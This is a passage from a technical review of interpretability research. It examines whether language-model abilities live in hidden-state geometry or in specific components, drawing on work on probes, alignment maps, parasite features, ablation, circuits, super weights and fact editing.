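The context was more regularly arranged in the successful sessions, especially in the upper layers, and Zeng and Wang compare this with an earlier finding about neurons in the human hippocampus. But in sessions where the model failed to apply the context to a new word, a probe could still read it nearly four times out of five, and close to 90 percent of the time just before the word appeared, so the model had the information but did not make good use of it.

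The arrangement also has to come from the prompt. Zeng and Wang drew new invented words for each session and paired them with answers arbitrarily, so the model could not have stored the relation between "baf" and a context in its token embeddings. The representation of the same word moves to a different place in the space as the history of rewards grows.

Part of the difference between the two groups of sessions may come from differences between models. Larger models succeeded more often, and the context was also easier to read from their hidden states. The groups pool sessions from all 11 models, and the significance test shuffles sessions across models, so the test cannot separate the effect of inference from the effect of model size.

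The interventions test this more directly. Ordinary next-token training on task sequences with different invented words raised the share of sessions with inference from 16.2 to 76.1 percent. It also raised the parallelism of the context direction from 0.48 to 0.64, although parallelism was not part of the training objective. In the other experiment, Zeng and Wang trained only the geometry, without next-token prediction. They sorted the hidden states by context, correct answer and outcome, and penalised the model when the differences between groups were not parallel. The share of sessions with inference rose to 43.2 percent.

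This penalty raised accuracy on the test trials by 17 percentage points when applied to the middle third of the layers and by 21 points when applied to the upper third. It raised accuracy by about 5 points when applied to the lower third, which was not statistically significant, so the larger gains did not come simply from additional training.

This is good evidence that the geometry and the ability are connected, but it is less clear that the geometry produces the ability. Sorting hidden states by the true context and the correct answer gives the model information about the task as well as favoring a particular shape. Training with the same penalty on arbitrary groups of trials would help separate these effects. The interventions also changed the weights, which may have changed much else in the model. A more direct test would keep the weights fixed, push the hidden state along the context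 direction in the middle of a session, and check whether the answers to all four words reverse.

### Solving a task by adding vectors

Lee and Vijayan (2026), in *Functional Subspace, Where Language Models Can Use Vector Algebra to Solve Problems*, did intervene during a run. They gave six models prompts with five worked examples and a question, such as five countries with their capitals and then a sixth country. The other tasks included antonyms and English–French translation. They reduced the hidden states to 30 principal components, the directions along which the states vary most, and asked whether the answer's position on each component was a weighted sum of two others:

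answer ≈ α · query + β · separator + γ

The query here is the country, and the separator is the punctuation mark between question and answer. Lee and Vijayan measured the fit with R², which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than always predicting the average. The three best fits for each model and task averaged between 0.65 and 0.99. When they shuffled the answers, the average fell to 0.01 or 0.02.

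The shuffled control rules out chance as an explanation for the fit, but it does not rule out token position. The data came from five successive positions in each prompt, so a component that only recorded how far along the prompt a token was would have similar values for a query, its separator and its answer. Such a component would fit the equation well without containing any information about capitals, and shuffling would still destroy the fit.

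The intervention is therefore more important. Lee and Vijayan changed the last separator in five middle layers along the three best-fitting components, and then by the same amount along the three worst-fitting ones. In three of the four models they tested, changes along the best components altered the answer in 96 to 100 percent of prompts, and changes along the worst did so in 1 to 25 percent. They write that the worst components had no effect, which their table contradicts, but the contrast is still large. The contrast was weaker in the fourth model, Gemma 3, where the figures for naming the company that makes a product were 9 and 6 percent.

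So the model's output depends much more on some directions than on others. But predicting only that the answer will change is a weak prediction, since damaging any important part of the calculation would change it. If the model finds a capital by adding vectors, a researcher should be able to choose a vector to add that changes the answer from "Paris" to "Berlin" specifically.

### Circles, helices and onions

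Addition is a good subject for this kind of research because researchers can work out from the mathematics which shapes to look for. If the digits 0 to 9 are spaced 36 degrees apart around a circle, adding the angles of two digits gives the last digit of their sum. For 7 + 5, the angles are 252 and 180 degrees, which add up to 432 degrees, or one full turn plus 72 degrees, the position of 2. The numbers 2 and 12 share the same point on the circle, but a helix separates them by height.

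Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that mid-sized language models represent numbers on a helix with several circles of different periods and a straight axis. They also replaced the models' hidden states with ones computed from the fitted helix, which largely preserved the models' ability to add. This is stronger evidence that the models use the helix than a plot of it would be, because the replacement states contain only the information that the helix captures.

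The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that a network stores each piece of information in a linear subspace, which can be a line, a plane or a flat space with more dimensions. If the hypothesis is true, rotating the hidden states is enough to separate one piece of information from the rest. A helix is compatible with the hypothesis because, although it is curved, it can lie inside a flat subspace with a few dimensions, just as a circle lies in a plane. It conflicts only with the narrower idea that every feature is a single straight direction.

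Some networks do depart from the hypothesis. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks that Csordás and others trained to repeat sequences of symbols. In these networks, a vector's direction stores the symbol and its size stores the position, so the code has layers like an onion. For example, let symbol A be (1,0) and symbol B be (0,1), and multiply the second symbol in a sequence by 0.1 before adding. The four possible sequences then become:

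| Sequence | Vector |
|---|---|
| A, A | (1.1, 0) |
| A, B | (1, 0.1) |
| B, A | (0.1, 1) |
| B, B | (0, 1.1) |

The vector determines both symbols. A linear probe can find the first symbol, which is A whenever the first entry exceeds 0.5. It cannot find the second, because the four points lie on a straight line along which the second symbol alternates between A and B. A researcher who used only linear probes would wrongly conclude that the network no longer encoded the second symbol. Geiger and colleagues knew of no such case in pretrained large language models, where linear methods had worked for arithmetic, factual recall, sentiment and several other tasks. But since researchers mostly search with linear methods, they would tend to miss any exceptions.

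### Geometry while abilities appear

If a model needs a certain geometry for an ability, the geometry should be in place by the time the ability appears in training. In *Anatomy of Capability Emergence*, Billa (2026) trained five small transformers, with 405,000 to 85 million weights, on eight tasks ranging from copying to multiplication. Each task had three levels of difficulty, giving 120 combinations of model, task and difficulty. Billa saved about 200 versions of each model during training and counted an ability as present once accuracy stayed above 10 percent for five saved versions in a row. At the middle level of difficulty, the smallest model could copy after 200 steps and multiply after 44,500.

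The main measure was the effective number of dimensions that a task's hidden states occupy. If the states vary equally along k directions and not at all along the others, this number is k. This number fell sharply for every task in the first 200 steps. For modular arithmetic (addition on a circle, as with hours on a clock), it fell to about 2, the number a circle needs, in models of every size. For ordinary addition, the minimum was about 4.

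On tasks that took more than 1,000 steps to learn, changes in this measure came before changes in accuracy in 75 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the size of the model. That fits the idea that the model first rearranges its hidden states and then gains the ability. However, the early geometry was a poor guide to which ability would come next:

| Which task will the model learn first? | Correct predictions |
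|---|---|
| One easy and one hard task | 88% |
| Two hard tasks | 78% |
| Two easy tasks | 27% |
| Two tasks whose order reverses between model sizes | 26% |

Guessing would get half of these right. The 88 percent accuracy adds little information, because multiplication is obviously harder than copying. Billa accordingly describes the contribution as "not a prediction tool".

The result was also weaker in models trained on ordinary text. Billa examined three models from Pythia, a family released with many saved versions from training. The initial fall in dimensions recurred, but the changes for a particular task did not consistently come before improvement on it, and in the smallest model they came after. Billa's explanation is that such training develops many abilities at once from overlapping material. The test sets were also small, with as few as 16 examples. All of this evidence is correlational,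 and Billa suggests freezing some layers during the early fall to see whether this delays the abilities.

### Evidence against a simple link

If good geometry made models more able, larger and better models should have better geometry. Yadav (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, reports that model size does not predict geometric quality in 15 language models, with a correlation of 0.07. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Yadav did not measure how well these models performed any task. "Quality" here means the effective dimension of the last layer, which is itself a geometric quantity, and "size" means the number of entries in a hidden state. The values listed for the 15 models also give a somewhat higher correlation, about 0.2. Yadav also treats growth in effective dimension from the first layer to the last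 as a sign of quality, and the listed values give a correlation of about 0.3 between that growth and size. With so few models, neither figure differs reliably from zero.

Other measures do increase with size. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) used probes to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in 67 sets of examples. Their success rate ranged from 13.4 percent of the sets in a model with 14 million weights to 94.0 percent in one with 14 billion, and size was its best predictor. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) found a strong relation between size and two measures of how 12 models spread out their representations of emotions. Whether size predicts a model's geometry therefore depends on which property is measured.

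Yadav's other experiments are stronger evidence against a simple link between effective dimension and accuracy, although Yadav takes them to support one. Among 52 image classifiers, those with a higher effective dimension in the last layer tended to be more accurate. Among eight language models trained to tell positive reviews from negative ones, those with a higher effective dimension tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.96). The number of categories may explain the reversal, since one direction is enough to separate two kinds of review, while separating a thousand kinds of object takes many. If so, whether a higher dimension is better depends on the task.

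Yadav also added noise to the last hidden layer of trained image classifiers. Across three networks, larger increases in effective dimension went with larger losses of accuracy, and Yadav concludes that worse geometry causes worse performance. However, noise destroys information as well as changing the geometry, and the loss of accuracy varied greatly between networks. In ResNet18, accuracy fell by only 1.5 percentage points although the effective dimension rose from 9.8 to about 229. In DenseNet121, accuracy fell by 75.7 points.

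Yadav also ran the reverse experiment, keeping only the strongest directions in ResNet18's last hidden layer and deleting the rest. Accuracy fell by 0.05 points with 9 of the 512 directions left, and by 3 points with 8 left. The sudden loss is probably because the network sorts pictures into ten categories, and keeping ten points equally far apart takes nine dimensions. A change of more than 200 in effective dimension thus did less harm than the further change of less than 1 from deleting the ninth direction, which the classifier needed.

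### Matching a network to an algorithm

A hypothesis about how a model uses its hidden states often takes the form of an algorithm. Geiger and colleagues discuss a task from psychology in which the participant judges whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. Two identical shapes followed by two identical faces should get the answer "yes", and so should two different shapes followed by two different faces. One possible algorithm computes whether the first pair matches (B₁) and whether the second pair matches (B₂), then answers "yes" if B₁ and B₂ are equal.

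Suppose the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "no". Replacing B₁ with its value from an example where the first pair differs would change the algorithm's answer to "yes". A network that uses this algorithm should change its answer too, but to check this, a researcher has to know where B₁ is in the hidden state.

An alignment map supplies that information. It is an invertible function φ that turns a hidden state into a new list of numbers, with one block of the list assigned to B₁. The test then has five steps:

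1. Run the network on both examples and save the hidden states at one layer.
2. Apply φ to both.
3. In the first list, replace the block for B₁ with the block from the second list.
4. Turn the result back into a hidden state with the inverse of φ, and let the network finish its run.
5. Compare the answer with the algorithm's answer after the same replacement.

Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the two agree. Distributed alignment search trains φ to maximize this accuracy while keeping the network's weights fixed. If the two always agree, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that interventions on the algorithm's variables have the same results as the corresponding interventions on the network. In a network trained on the task with pairs, Geiger and others found no groups of neurons that matched the algorithm's two variables, but rotating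 the hidden states was enough to reveal both variables.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that two descriptions can agree under all corresponding interventions without specifying which part of the network represents which variable. Locating the variables also requires assigning a separate block to each one. When an alignment map φ is used, the blocks are parts of φ(h) rather than of the network as built, so the location depends on φ.

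### Why an unrestricted map proves too much

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if φ can be any invertible function, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network, given five assumptions:

- There are at most countably many possible inputs, as there are with finite texts.
- Different inputs lead to different hidden states at every layer.
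- At every layer, each possible output has some hidden state that would produce it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

These assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that randomly initialised transformers almost certainly satisfy the second, ignoring rounding. The third can fail in theory for language models because their hidden states have far fewer entries than there are tokens in the vocabulary, but it seems to hold well in practice.

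The assumptions leave φ so much freedom because, if every input has its own hidden state, that state identifies the input. φ can therefore assign each hidden state whatever values the algorithm's variables would have for that input, even if the network never computes them. Exchanging a value then usually gives a combination that matches no hidden state the network has produced. The inverse of φ can send that combination to any hidden state, and by the third assumption there is always one that leads to the output the algorithm requires, so the calculation takes place in φ.

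Sutter and colleagues then tested whether such maps can be learned in practice, including for networks that do not solve the task. On the task with two pairs, a small network with random weights reached an interchange-intervention accuracy of over 80 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

Sutter and colleagues' other task was indirect object identification. In a typical prompt, two friends, Juana and Kristi, find a mango, and the text ends with "Kristi gave it to". The correct next word is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the person who acts in the second sentence was named first or second, and it outputs the other name. They used four Pythia models with 31 to 410 million weights, of which only the two largest learn the task. With a nonlinear alignment map, randomly initialised models of all four sizes matched the algorithm in 100 percent of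 cases. A random network cannot be carrying out an algorithm for finding indirect objects, so even a perfect match does not show that a network is carrying one out.

Every kind of map failed for an algorithm that copies the first object in the task with pairs. Accuracy stayed near 50 percent, apparently because even the nonlinear maps were too small. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can find it from a limited number of examples.

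The largest model began to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps. A nonlinear map with eight layers matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers achieved a perfect match only later in training, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model, roughly in step with the model's own accuracy. Simpler maps also improved gradually in the small network for the task with pairs. This suggests that training makes information that was present all along easier to extract. The complexity of the map needed may therefore be more informative than the map's score.

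### Restricting the map to linear functions

Allowing only linear maps would prevent them from attaching arbitrary values to arbitrary hidden states. Sutter and colleagues accept this restriction where there is independent reason to believe the linear representation hypothesis, but they call the general case a dilemma. A linear map may miss information that the network stores in another form, such as the onion code, while the theory does not determine how complex a nonlinear map may be. Sutter and colleagues also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even linear maps had partly learned the task themselves.

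Researchers can also choose between allowing only rotations and allowing all invertible linear maps. Models with the same outputs can have different angles between their hidden states, so a rotation might separate two variables in one model and fail in another. Allowing all invertible linear maps avoids this problem but gives researchers somewhat more freedom in choosing the map.

*Parasite Features*, the 2026 follow-up, shows that even rotations allow false positives. Its example starts from the inert gender neuron. Let the hidden state be (g, n), where g is −3 for a man and 3 for a woman, and n is −1 for a singular subject and 1 for a plural one. The later layers don't use g and output "are" whenever n is positive. "The man next to the counter" has the state (−3, −1), "the woman next to the counter" has (3, −1), and the model correctly continues both with "is".

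A researcher could also use the coordinates u = g + n and v = n − g, which rotate the original axes by 45 degrees and change the scale. The man has u = −4 and v = 2, and the woman has u = 2 and v = −4. If the researcher replaces the man's u with the woman's, the state becomes u = 2 and v = 2. In the original coordinates this is g = 0 and n = 2, so the model writes "are". The reverse exchange gives n = −4 and "is". The researcher would seem to have found a variable through which the subject's gender controls the verb's number, but neither English nor the model contains such a rule.

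The map has joined a direction that carries information to another direction that affects the output. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. In the example, swapping u between two women would expose the mistake, because the swap changes nothing and the model still writes "is" where the supposed rule requires "are". A test that used only pairs of different gender would miss it. Using linear maps, the researchers also found parasite features in trained language models for grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

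### Asking for generalisation

Another reply is to test the map on examples unlike those used to fit it. Sutter and colleagues trained alignment maps for the sentences about indirect objects with one set of names and tested them with another, and accuracy was low. The perfect scores had come from new sentences with familiar names, so the usual test on held-out data was not strict enough to catch the problem.

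Geiger and colleagues focus on generalisation. They accept that even an unrestricted map shows that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense, because a researcher can use the map to control the network's output. But they deny that this is always a good explanation. People usually want to know what a system will do with new inputs or after more training, rather than to explain a fixed list of answers, and an algorithm is useful if it lets them predict that.

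Their example is a child who succeeds at the task with pairs of shapes and faces. A child who really compares two judgments of sameness should also succeed with arrows that point up or down. For language models, they cite Huang and colleagues, who studied a task of judging whether a price lies between two others. Huang and colleagues used linear maps to locate variables that helped predict whether a model would still answer correctly when the prompt changed, for instance from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira. An alignment map that had only memorised its examples could not help predict this.

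This reply sets a convincing standard for explanations, but it makes success a matter of degree, since a map may work for new names and fail for a new sentence structure. It also does not rule out some parasite features. In the inert-neuron example, the false rule would extend to any new noun whose gender the neuron registers, so testing more nouns would not reveal that the model does not use the neuron.

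### Tying the map to what the network reads

Geiger and colleagues also ask that the parts of a hidden state that represent the algorithm's variables be "native" to the way the network works. They illustrate this with a circuit that solves the task with pairs. The circuit stores D₁, whether the first pair matches, but never uses it. It computes the final answer, D₂, directly from all four objects and outputs it.

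The circuit has no variable for whether the second pair matches, but we can work this out from D₁ and D₂. For example, if the first pair matches and the final answer is "yes", the second pair must match too. An alignment map can therefore translate the circuit into the algorithm with B₁ and B₂. But changing the stored value of D₁ would have no effect, so under this map, changing B₁ in the algorithm corresponds to replacing the rule by which the circuit computes D₂. Most people would deny that this circuit compares two judgments of sameness, and they could cite the complexity of the required intervention as a reason.

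Linear maps have some support because the next layer of a transformer begins by taking inner products with the (normalised) hidden state. It can therefore easily read information that lies along a direction, but it could not undo an eight-layer nonlinear code in one step. However, a layer may not use all the information it could read. The inert neuron for gender, for example, lies along a direction, but no weight connects it to anything.

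A stricter test would therefore separately examine the direction from which the map takes its information and the direction through which it changes the output. In the example, changing n alone changes the verb, while changing g alone does not, so gender cannot control the verb. Real models are harder to judge because their directions are seldom completely inert, and *Parasite Features* acknowledges that defining when two directions in a deep network operate independently is not simple.

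## Whether abilities sit in particular components

The rival to Singh's view is that abilities sit in particular components, such as neurons, attention heads or weights. These are easier to tell apart than directions in a hidden state, which are hard to distinguish, as the parasite features show. The architecture separates the components, and a researcher can switch one off without first fitting an alignment map. If removing 200 neurons took away a model's grammar and left everything else intact, it would be odd to say that the grammar belonged to the space as a whole.

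### What removing a part can show

Ablation means switching off part of a network and checking what the model can still do. The simplest way is to set the part's output to zero, but the zero itself can cause errors. Suppose a neuron has the value 5 for singular subjects and 6 for plural ones. Later layers have only received values in that range, so a zero might disrupt them in ways unrelated to grammar. Mean ablation sets the neuron to its average, 5.5, which removes the information about whether the subject is singular or plural and little else.

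If removing a component eliminates an ability, the component is necessary for it, at least while the rest of the network stays as it is. To test whether a set of components is sufficient, a researcher removes everything else and checks whether the ability remains. A circuit is a set of components that performs a task, together with the connections between them.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, express both tests as numbers. Let m be the score of the correct verb form minus the score of the wrong one, averaged over many sentences. Then

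faithfulness = [m(circuit alone) − m(all ablated)] / [m(intact model) − m(all ablated)]

Completeness is the same fraction computed with the circuit removed and the rest of the model intact. If m is 4 in the intact model, 0 with everything ablated, 3.8 with the circuit alone and 0.2 without it, faithfulness is 0.95 and completeness is 0.05. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so lower completeness is better, despite the name.

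A circuit can pass both tests without being specific to the task. Unplugging a computer stops its chess program, but the power cord isn't specific to chess. Neuropsychologists address this problem by looking for a double dissociation, in which damage to A impairs one task and spares another, while damage to B does the reverse. If only the first half of the pattern occurs, the first task might simply be harder. Even the full pattern does not prove that the network has separate modules. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 1993 in which Plaut and Shallice produced a double dissociation by damaging a network without them.

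Roll and colleagues damaged five language models with about a billion weights each and scored the output for symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. Damage to feedforward layers made the text vaguer and more likely to drift off topic, while damage to attention affected fluency and word forms more. But the effects overlapped heavily. At least one symptom appeared in 59.4 percent of responses after feedforward damage and 56.8 percent after attention damage, and the largest shift they list for a single symptom of feedforward damage is 2.2 percentage points. The two kinds of component do differ, but the results are far from a double dissociation.

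### Two heads for one job

Removing components one at a time can miss an ability entirely. Suppose two attention heads, A and B, each add 1 to the same entry of the hidden state when they detect the right name in a text. A later layer gives that name a score of 4 if the entry is at least 1, and 0 otherwise. The only other candidate is a wrong name with a score of 0. Removing either head alone leaves the entry at 1, so the right name still scores 4.

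| Heads working | Entry in the hidden state | Probability of the right name |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | 98% |
| A only | 1 | 98% |
| B only | 1 | 98% |
| Neither | 0 | 50% |

Removing the heads one at a time would have no effect, so a researcher might conclude that the ability is spread through the whole network, although it depends on exactly two heads. Head A alone has a perfect faithfulness of 1 because it can perform the task without B. Its completeness is also 1, the worst possible value, because B can perform the task when A is removed. If the later layer required an entry of 2 instead, removing either head would eliminate the ability, and each head would seem to be its only location.

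Testing every combination is impractical. A model with 1,024 heads, such as Llama-2-7B, has 523,776 pairs of heads and over 178 million triples.

Backup of this kind occurs in real models. In 2022, Wang and colleagues analysed how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like the one about Juana, Kristi and the mango. Kelly, in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, describes the resulting circuit as 26 heads in seven groups, each with its own role. One group, the "name movers", copies the right name to the end of the sentence. When Wang and colleagues ablated these heads, the model's preference for the right name fell by only about 5 percent, because other heads took over. McGrath and colleagues reported in *The Hydra Effect* (2023) that whole attention layers also compensate for one another. Rushing and Nanda (2024) found such self-repair for individual heads on ordinary text, although it was noisy and usually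 incomplete. Part of this self-repair occurred because removing a head's contribution can shrink the residual stream, and the final normalisation then magnifies whatever remains.

Larger models seem to have more redundancy. Roll and colleagues could produce symptoms in the small models by damaging one component in one layer. In a model with 7 billion weights, ablating a single layer had no detectable effect, and ablating pairs of layers had very little. Symptoms returned when they damaged several layers together. When they set a quarter of the weights in one type of feedforward matrix to zero, 41 percent of responses became repetitive.

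*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for sets of attention heads whose removal makes a model's language resemble a given type of aphasia. A classifier trained on transcripts of people with and without aphasia labels the damaged model's retelling of Cinderella or its explanation of how to make a sandwich. The search ranks heads by the effect of removing each alone, removes them cumulatively in that order until the classifier detects the intended type of aphasia, and then restores every head whose removal wasn't needed. It succeeded in 38 of 42 combinations of model, task and target, and human experts agreed with the classifier's labels for 90 percent of the damaged models' answers. But the sets for different types of aphasia overlapped substantially, and their effects depended on the kind of text used to train the classifier. The search selects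 heads because removing them produces a given symptom, so it does not establish that those heads normally handle only grammar. Ranking heads by their separate effects could also put two heads near the bottom if each can compensate for the loss of the other.

### Small circuits in ordinary and sparse models

The best evidence for components comes from circuits that are both small and well tested. Arora and colleagues found that about 200 of the roughly 459,000 feedforward neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness on subject–verb agreement, in sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars have". The figure of 200 can overstate the number of distinct neurons, since a neuron that matters at two positions counts twice. But the test ablated only feedforward neurons and left attention to move information between positions, so the circuit does not contain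 everything the model needs for agreement.

The size of a circuit also depends on which units researchers divide the network into. Arora and colleagues found circuits about 100 times as large when they used the entries of feedforward layers' output vectors instead of the neurons inside those layers. This is probably because each neuron applies a nonlinear function to its own value, so individual neurons have a role in the computation. The entries of the output vector have no such role, and the same information could be represented along any other set of axes. An ability can therefore look spread out because the researcher chose the wrong units.

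The same study examined questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For the Dallas question, the researchers traced 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with clear descriptions, which fell into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. Changing the activation of a single neuron in layer 23 switched the model's first choice from the capital to the state in most of the 50 such questions they tested.

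Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a similar circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. They trained a substitute network with 30 million "features", units that tend to respond to one recognisable concept, and used it to choose interventions to try on the real model. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and inhibiting the "capital" features did the reverse. This is the pattern of a double dissociation, though between steps of one task rather than two abilities. Replacing "Texas" with "California" changed the answer to "Sacramento". They report that the method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their examples are successes rather than a fair sample. The features are also combinations learned in training, so they are not components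 in the way neurons are.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models in which most weights are forced to be zero. In the sparsest, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. The circuits for 20 simple Python tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early layer computes two values at the opening mark. The first is positive for any quotation mark, and the second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first value to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the text. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Mean-ablating the rest of the model preserves performance on the task, while removing the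 circuit severely harms it.

In a second circuit, the model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text to tell whether a list lies inside another list. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and lead the model to close too few brackets, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, so the mechanism may not be unique to sparse models.

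Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues doubt that they will ever match frontier models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many individual weights in sparse models have a recognisable function, while those in dense models generally do not. Compact circuits are therefore possible for simple tasks, but ordinary training does little to encourage them.

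### Single weights that ruin a model

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that in some models, setting a single weight out of billions to zero could raise perplexity a thousandfold and reduce test scores to the level of guessing. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the experiment with the weights that Yu and colleagues had listed for two models. Perplexity rose by a factor of 3,663 in OLMo-1B, which had two listed weights, and by a factor of about 4,400 in OLMo-7B, which had four.

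They also removed the largest weights from five models for which they had no such list, with no measurable effect. Those models may still have critical weights, because Yu and colleagues found theirs by looking for extreme activations, not extreme weights. Whether a model has such weights seems to vary with architecture. In mixture-of-experts models, each token passes through only a few of many feedforward blocks, called experts. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (undated) describes a very small number of experts that are critical in such models. But Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, found critical single weights in only one of the models tested, Qwen3.

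The model needs these weights to work, but that doesn't show that its abilities are located in them. According to a summary by Apple, whose researchers discovered them, such a weight makes one entry of the hidden state extremely large. The residual stream carries that value through the later layers, where it keeps the probability of common function words low. Without the weight, those words crowd out all others.

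Much of the model's knowledge may survive the removal. OLMo-7B still answered 60.5 percent of four-choice science questions correctly, compared with 73.3 percent before the removal and 25 percent for guessing. It could no longer write usable text, but it often still gave the right answer a better score than the three wrong ones. The weight is necessary for fluent writing but hardly specific to any one ability.

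### Small changes made by reinforcement learning

If reinforcement learning changed only a few weights, those weights would be a natural place to look for the gains in mathematics that it brings. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after such training and found that 68.5 to 96.0 percent of the weights had not changed, whereas ordinary training on example answers left only 6 to 15 percent unchanged. They then repeated the reinforcement learning from the start, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. One model trained this way scored 72.2 percent on MATH500, compared with 69.8 percent for the fully trained model, and the two models' weights were almost identical.

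However, these weights are spread throughout the model. Nearly every matrix in every layer had a similar share of changes. The changes also had over 99 percent of the highest possible rank, so they were not confined to a few directions. The researchers could choose the subnetwork only after running the full training.

Rounding explains at least part of why most weights appear not to change. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that about 99 percent of weights receive a nonzero training signal at each step, yet about 99 percent keep the same value in the 16-bit format BF16. In that format, a change smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight's size can be lost to rounding. For a weight of 0.02, that threshold is about 0.00008. A typical training step is about 0.000003, so the weight would have to move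 in the same direction for about 26 steps before its 16-bit value changed. With 32-bit numbers, nearly all weights change. In one run described in *SparseRL-Sync* (2026), only 0.54 percent of the 32-bit weights were the same after an update.

Reinforcement learning does appear to change fewer weights than other training. Using a count designed for the 16-bit format, *The Path Not Taken* (2025) still reports that reinforcement learning leaves 36 to 92 percent of weights unchanged, against 0.6 to 18.8 percent for training on examples. But *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that the unchanged share shrinks as training continues. Even if only a few weights changed, they would show only where the trained model differs from the base model. Those weights work together with billions of others, so they need not contain the ability themselves.

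### Editing facts

Earlier research tried to find where a model stores individual facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues gave a model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and disturbed the vectors for "Space Needle" until it no longer answered "Seattle". They then patched in hidden states from the undisturbed run, one at a time. States from feedforward layers in the middle of the network, at the last token of the subject, did the most to restore the answer.

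They took this to be where the model looks up the fact, and developed a method for rewriting it there. The method slightly changes one feedforward matrix so that the vector for the subject produces a new output, while changing the outputs for other inputs as little as possible. Such an edit could make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, including in prompts worded differently. The success of the edits seemed to confirm the location.

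Hase and colleagues tested that inference in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). For many facts, they measured how strongly each layer restored the answer and how well an edit to that layer worked. The two were essentially unrelated, and edits often succeeded in layers where the tracing method had found little. A successful edit to a layer therefore does not show that the layer stored the fact. Such edits may work because contributions add up in the residual stream, so an edit that adds "Rome" at one point can outweigh a "Seattle" that comes from another.

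Localisation can be useful for editing, but how useful depends on the evidence used to find the location. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) reported that edits to components involved in looking up a fact held up better under new question formats and further training than edits to components chosen by their effect on the output.

### Confining an ability during training

Even if ordinary training spreads abilities across a model, a different training method might keep them in one place. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues proposed such a method in *Gradient Routing* (2024). Before training, they reserve some of the network's units for a certain kind of text. When the model learns from that text, only the weights of the reserved units change. After training, they remove those units and check whether the model has lost the ability it learned from that text.

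Shilov, Cloud and colleagues developed the idea in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) by training a small model on Wikipedia with biology assigned to reserved weights. Deleting those weights removed much of the model's knowledge of biology and largely preserved the rest. Relearning the biology took about seven times as much training as it did after a common method of suppressing knowledge in a finished model, which suggests that deletion removed the knowledge rather than hiding it. These experiments nearly meet the "confined to" reading of location, and they make it hard to maintain that a neural network's abilities must belong to the whole network. So far they concern small models and subjects that are easy to label. An ability such as reasoning, which almost every kind of text might train, would be harder to assign to reserved weights.

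Choosing important weights in a finished model and training only those is much less successful. Subramanian and colleagues trained only the largest weights of OLMo-1B (between 100 and 8,192 of them) on science questions, and the model's accuracy fell from about 61 percent to about 25 percent, the level of guessing. Training 4,096 random weights in the same type of matrix raised accuracy to 64 percent. The experiment is weaker evidence about critical weights than the paper's title suggests, because most of the selected weights were merely large. But it shows that a weight's size is a poor guide to where a model can learn.

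### When taking a system apart works

In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), the philosophers of science William Bechtel and Robert Richardson studied this kind of research in biology and psychology. They describe two strategies that usually go together. Decomposition divides what a system does into simpler operations, and localisation assigns each operation to a part of the system. They regard both as heuristics that are worth trying first but may fail.

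Researchers often begin by attributing a whole activity to one part. In 1897, Eduard Buchner found that an extract of yeast could ferment sugar without living cells, and he attributed fermentation to a single enzyme, zymase. He was wrong about the single enzyme, but his work led biochemists to a chain of about a dozen reactions, in which different enzymes contribute different steps and none ferments sugar by itself. Similarly, in the circuit for state capitals, one group of neurons gets from Dallas to Texas, and others help to turn "Texas" and "capital" into "Austin".

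The strategies work best in what Herbert Simon called nearly decomposable systems, where the elements within each part interact much more with each other than with the other parts. They fail when a part's contribution depends so heavily on the other parts that the part has no stable operation of its own. Bechtel and Richardson gave the neural networks of their time as an example of systems whose behaviour is explained mostly by how their parts are organised.

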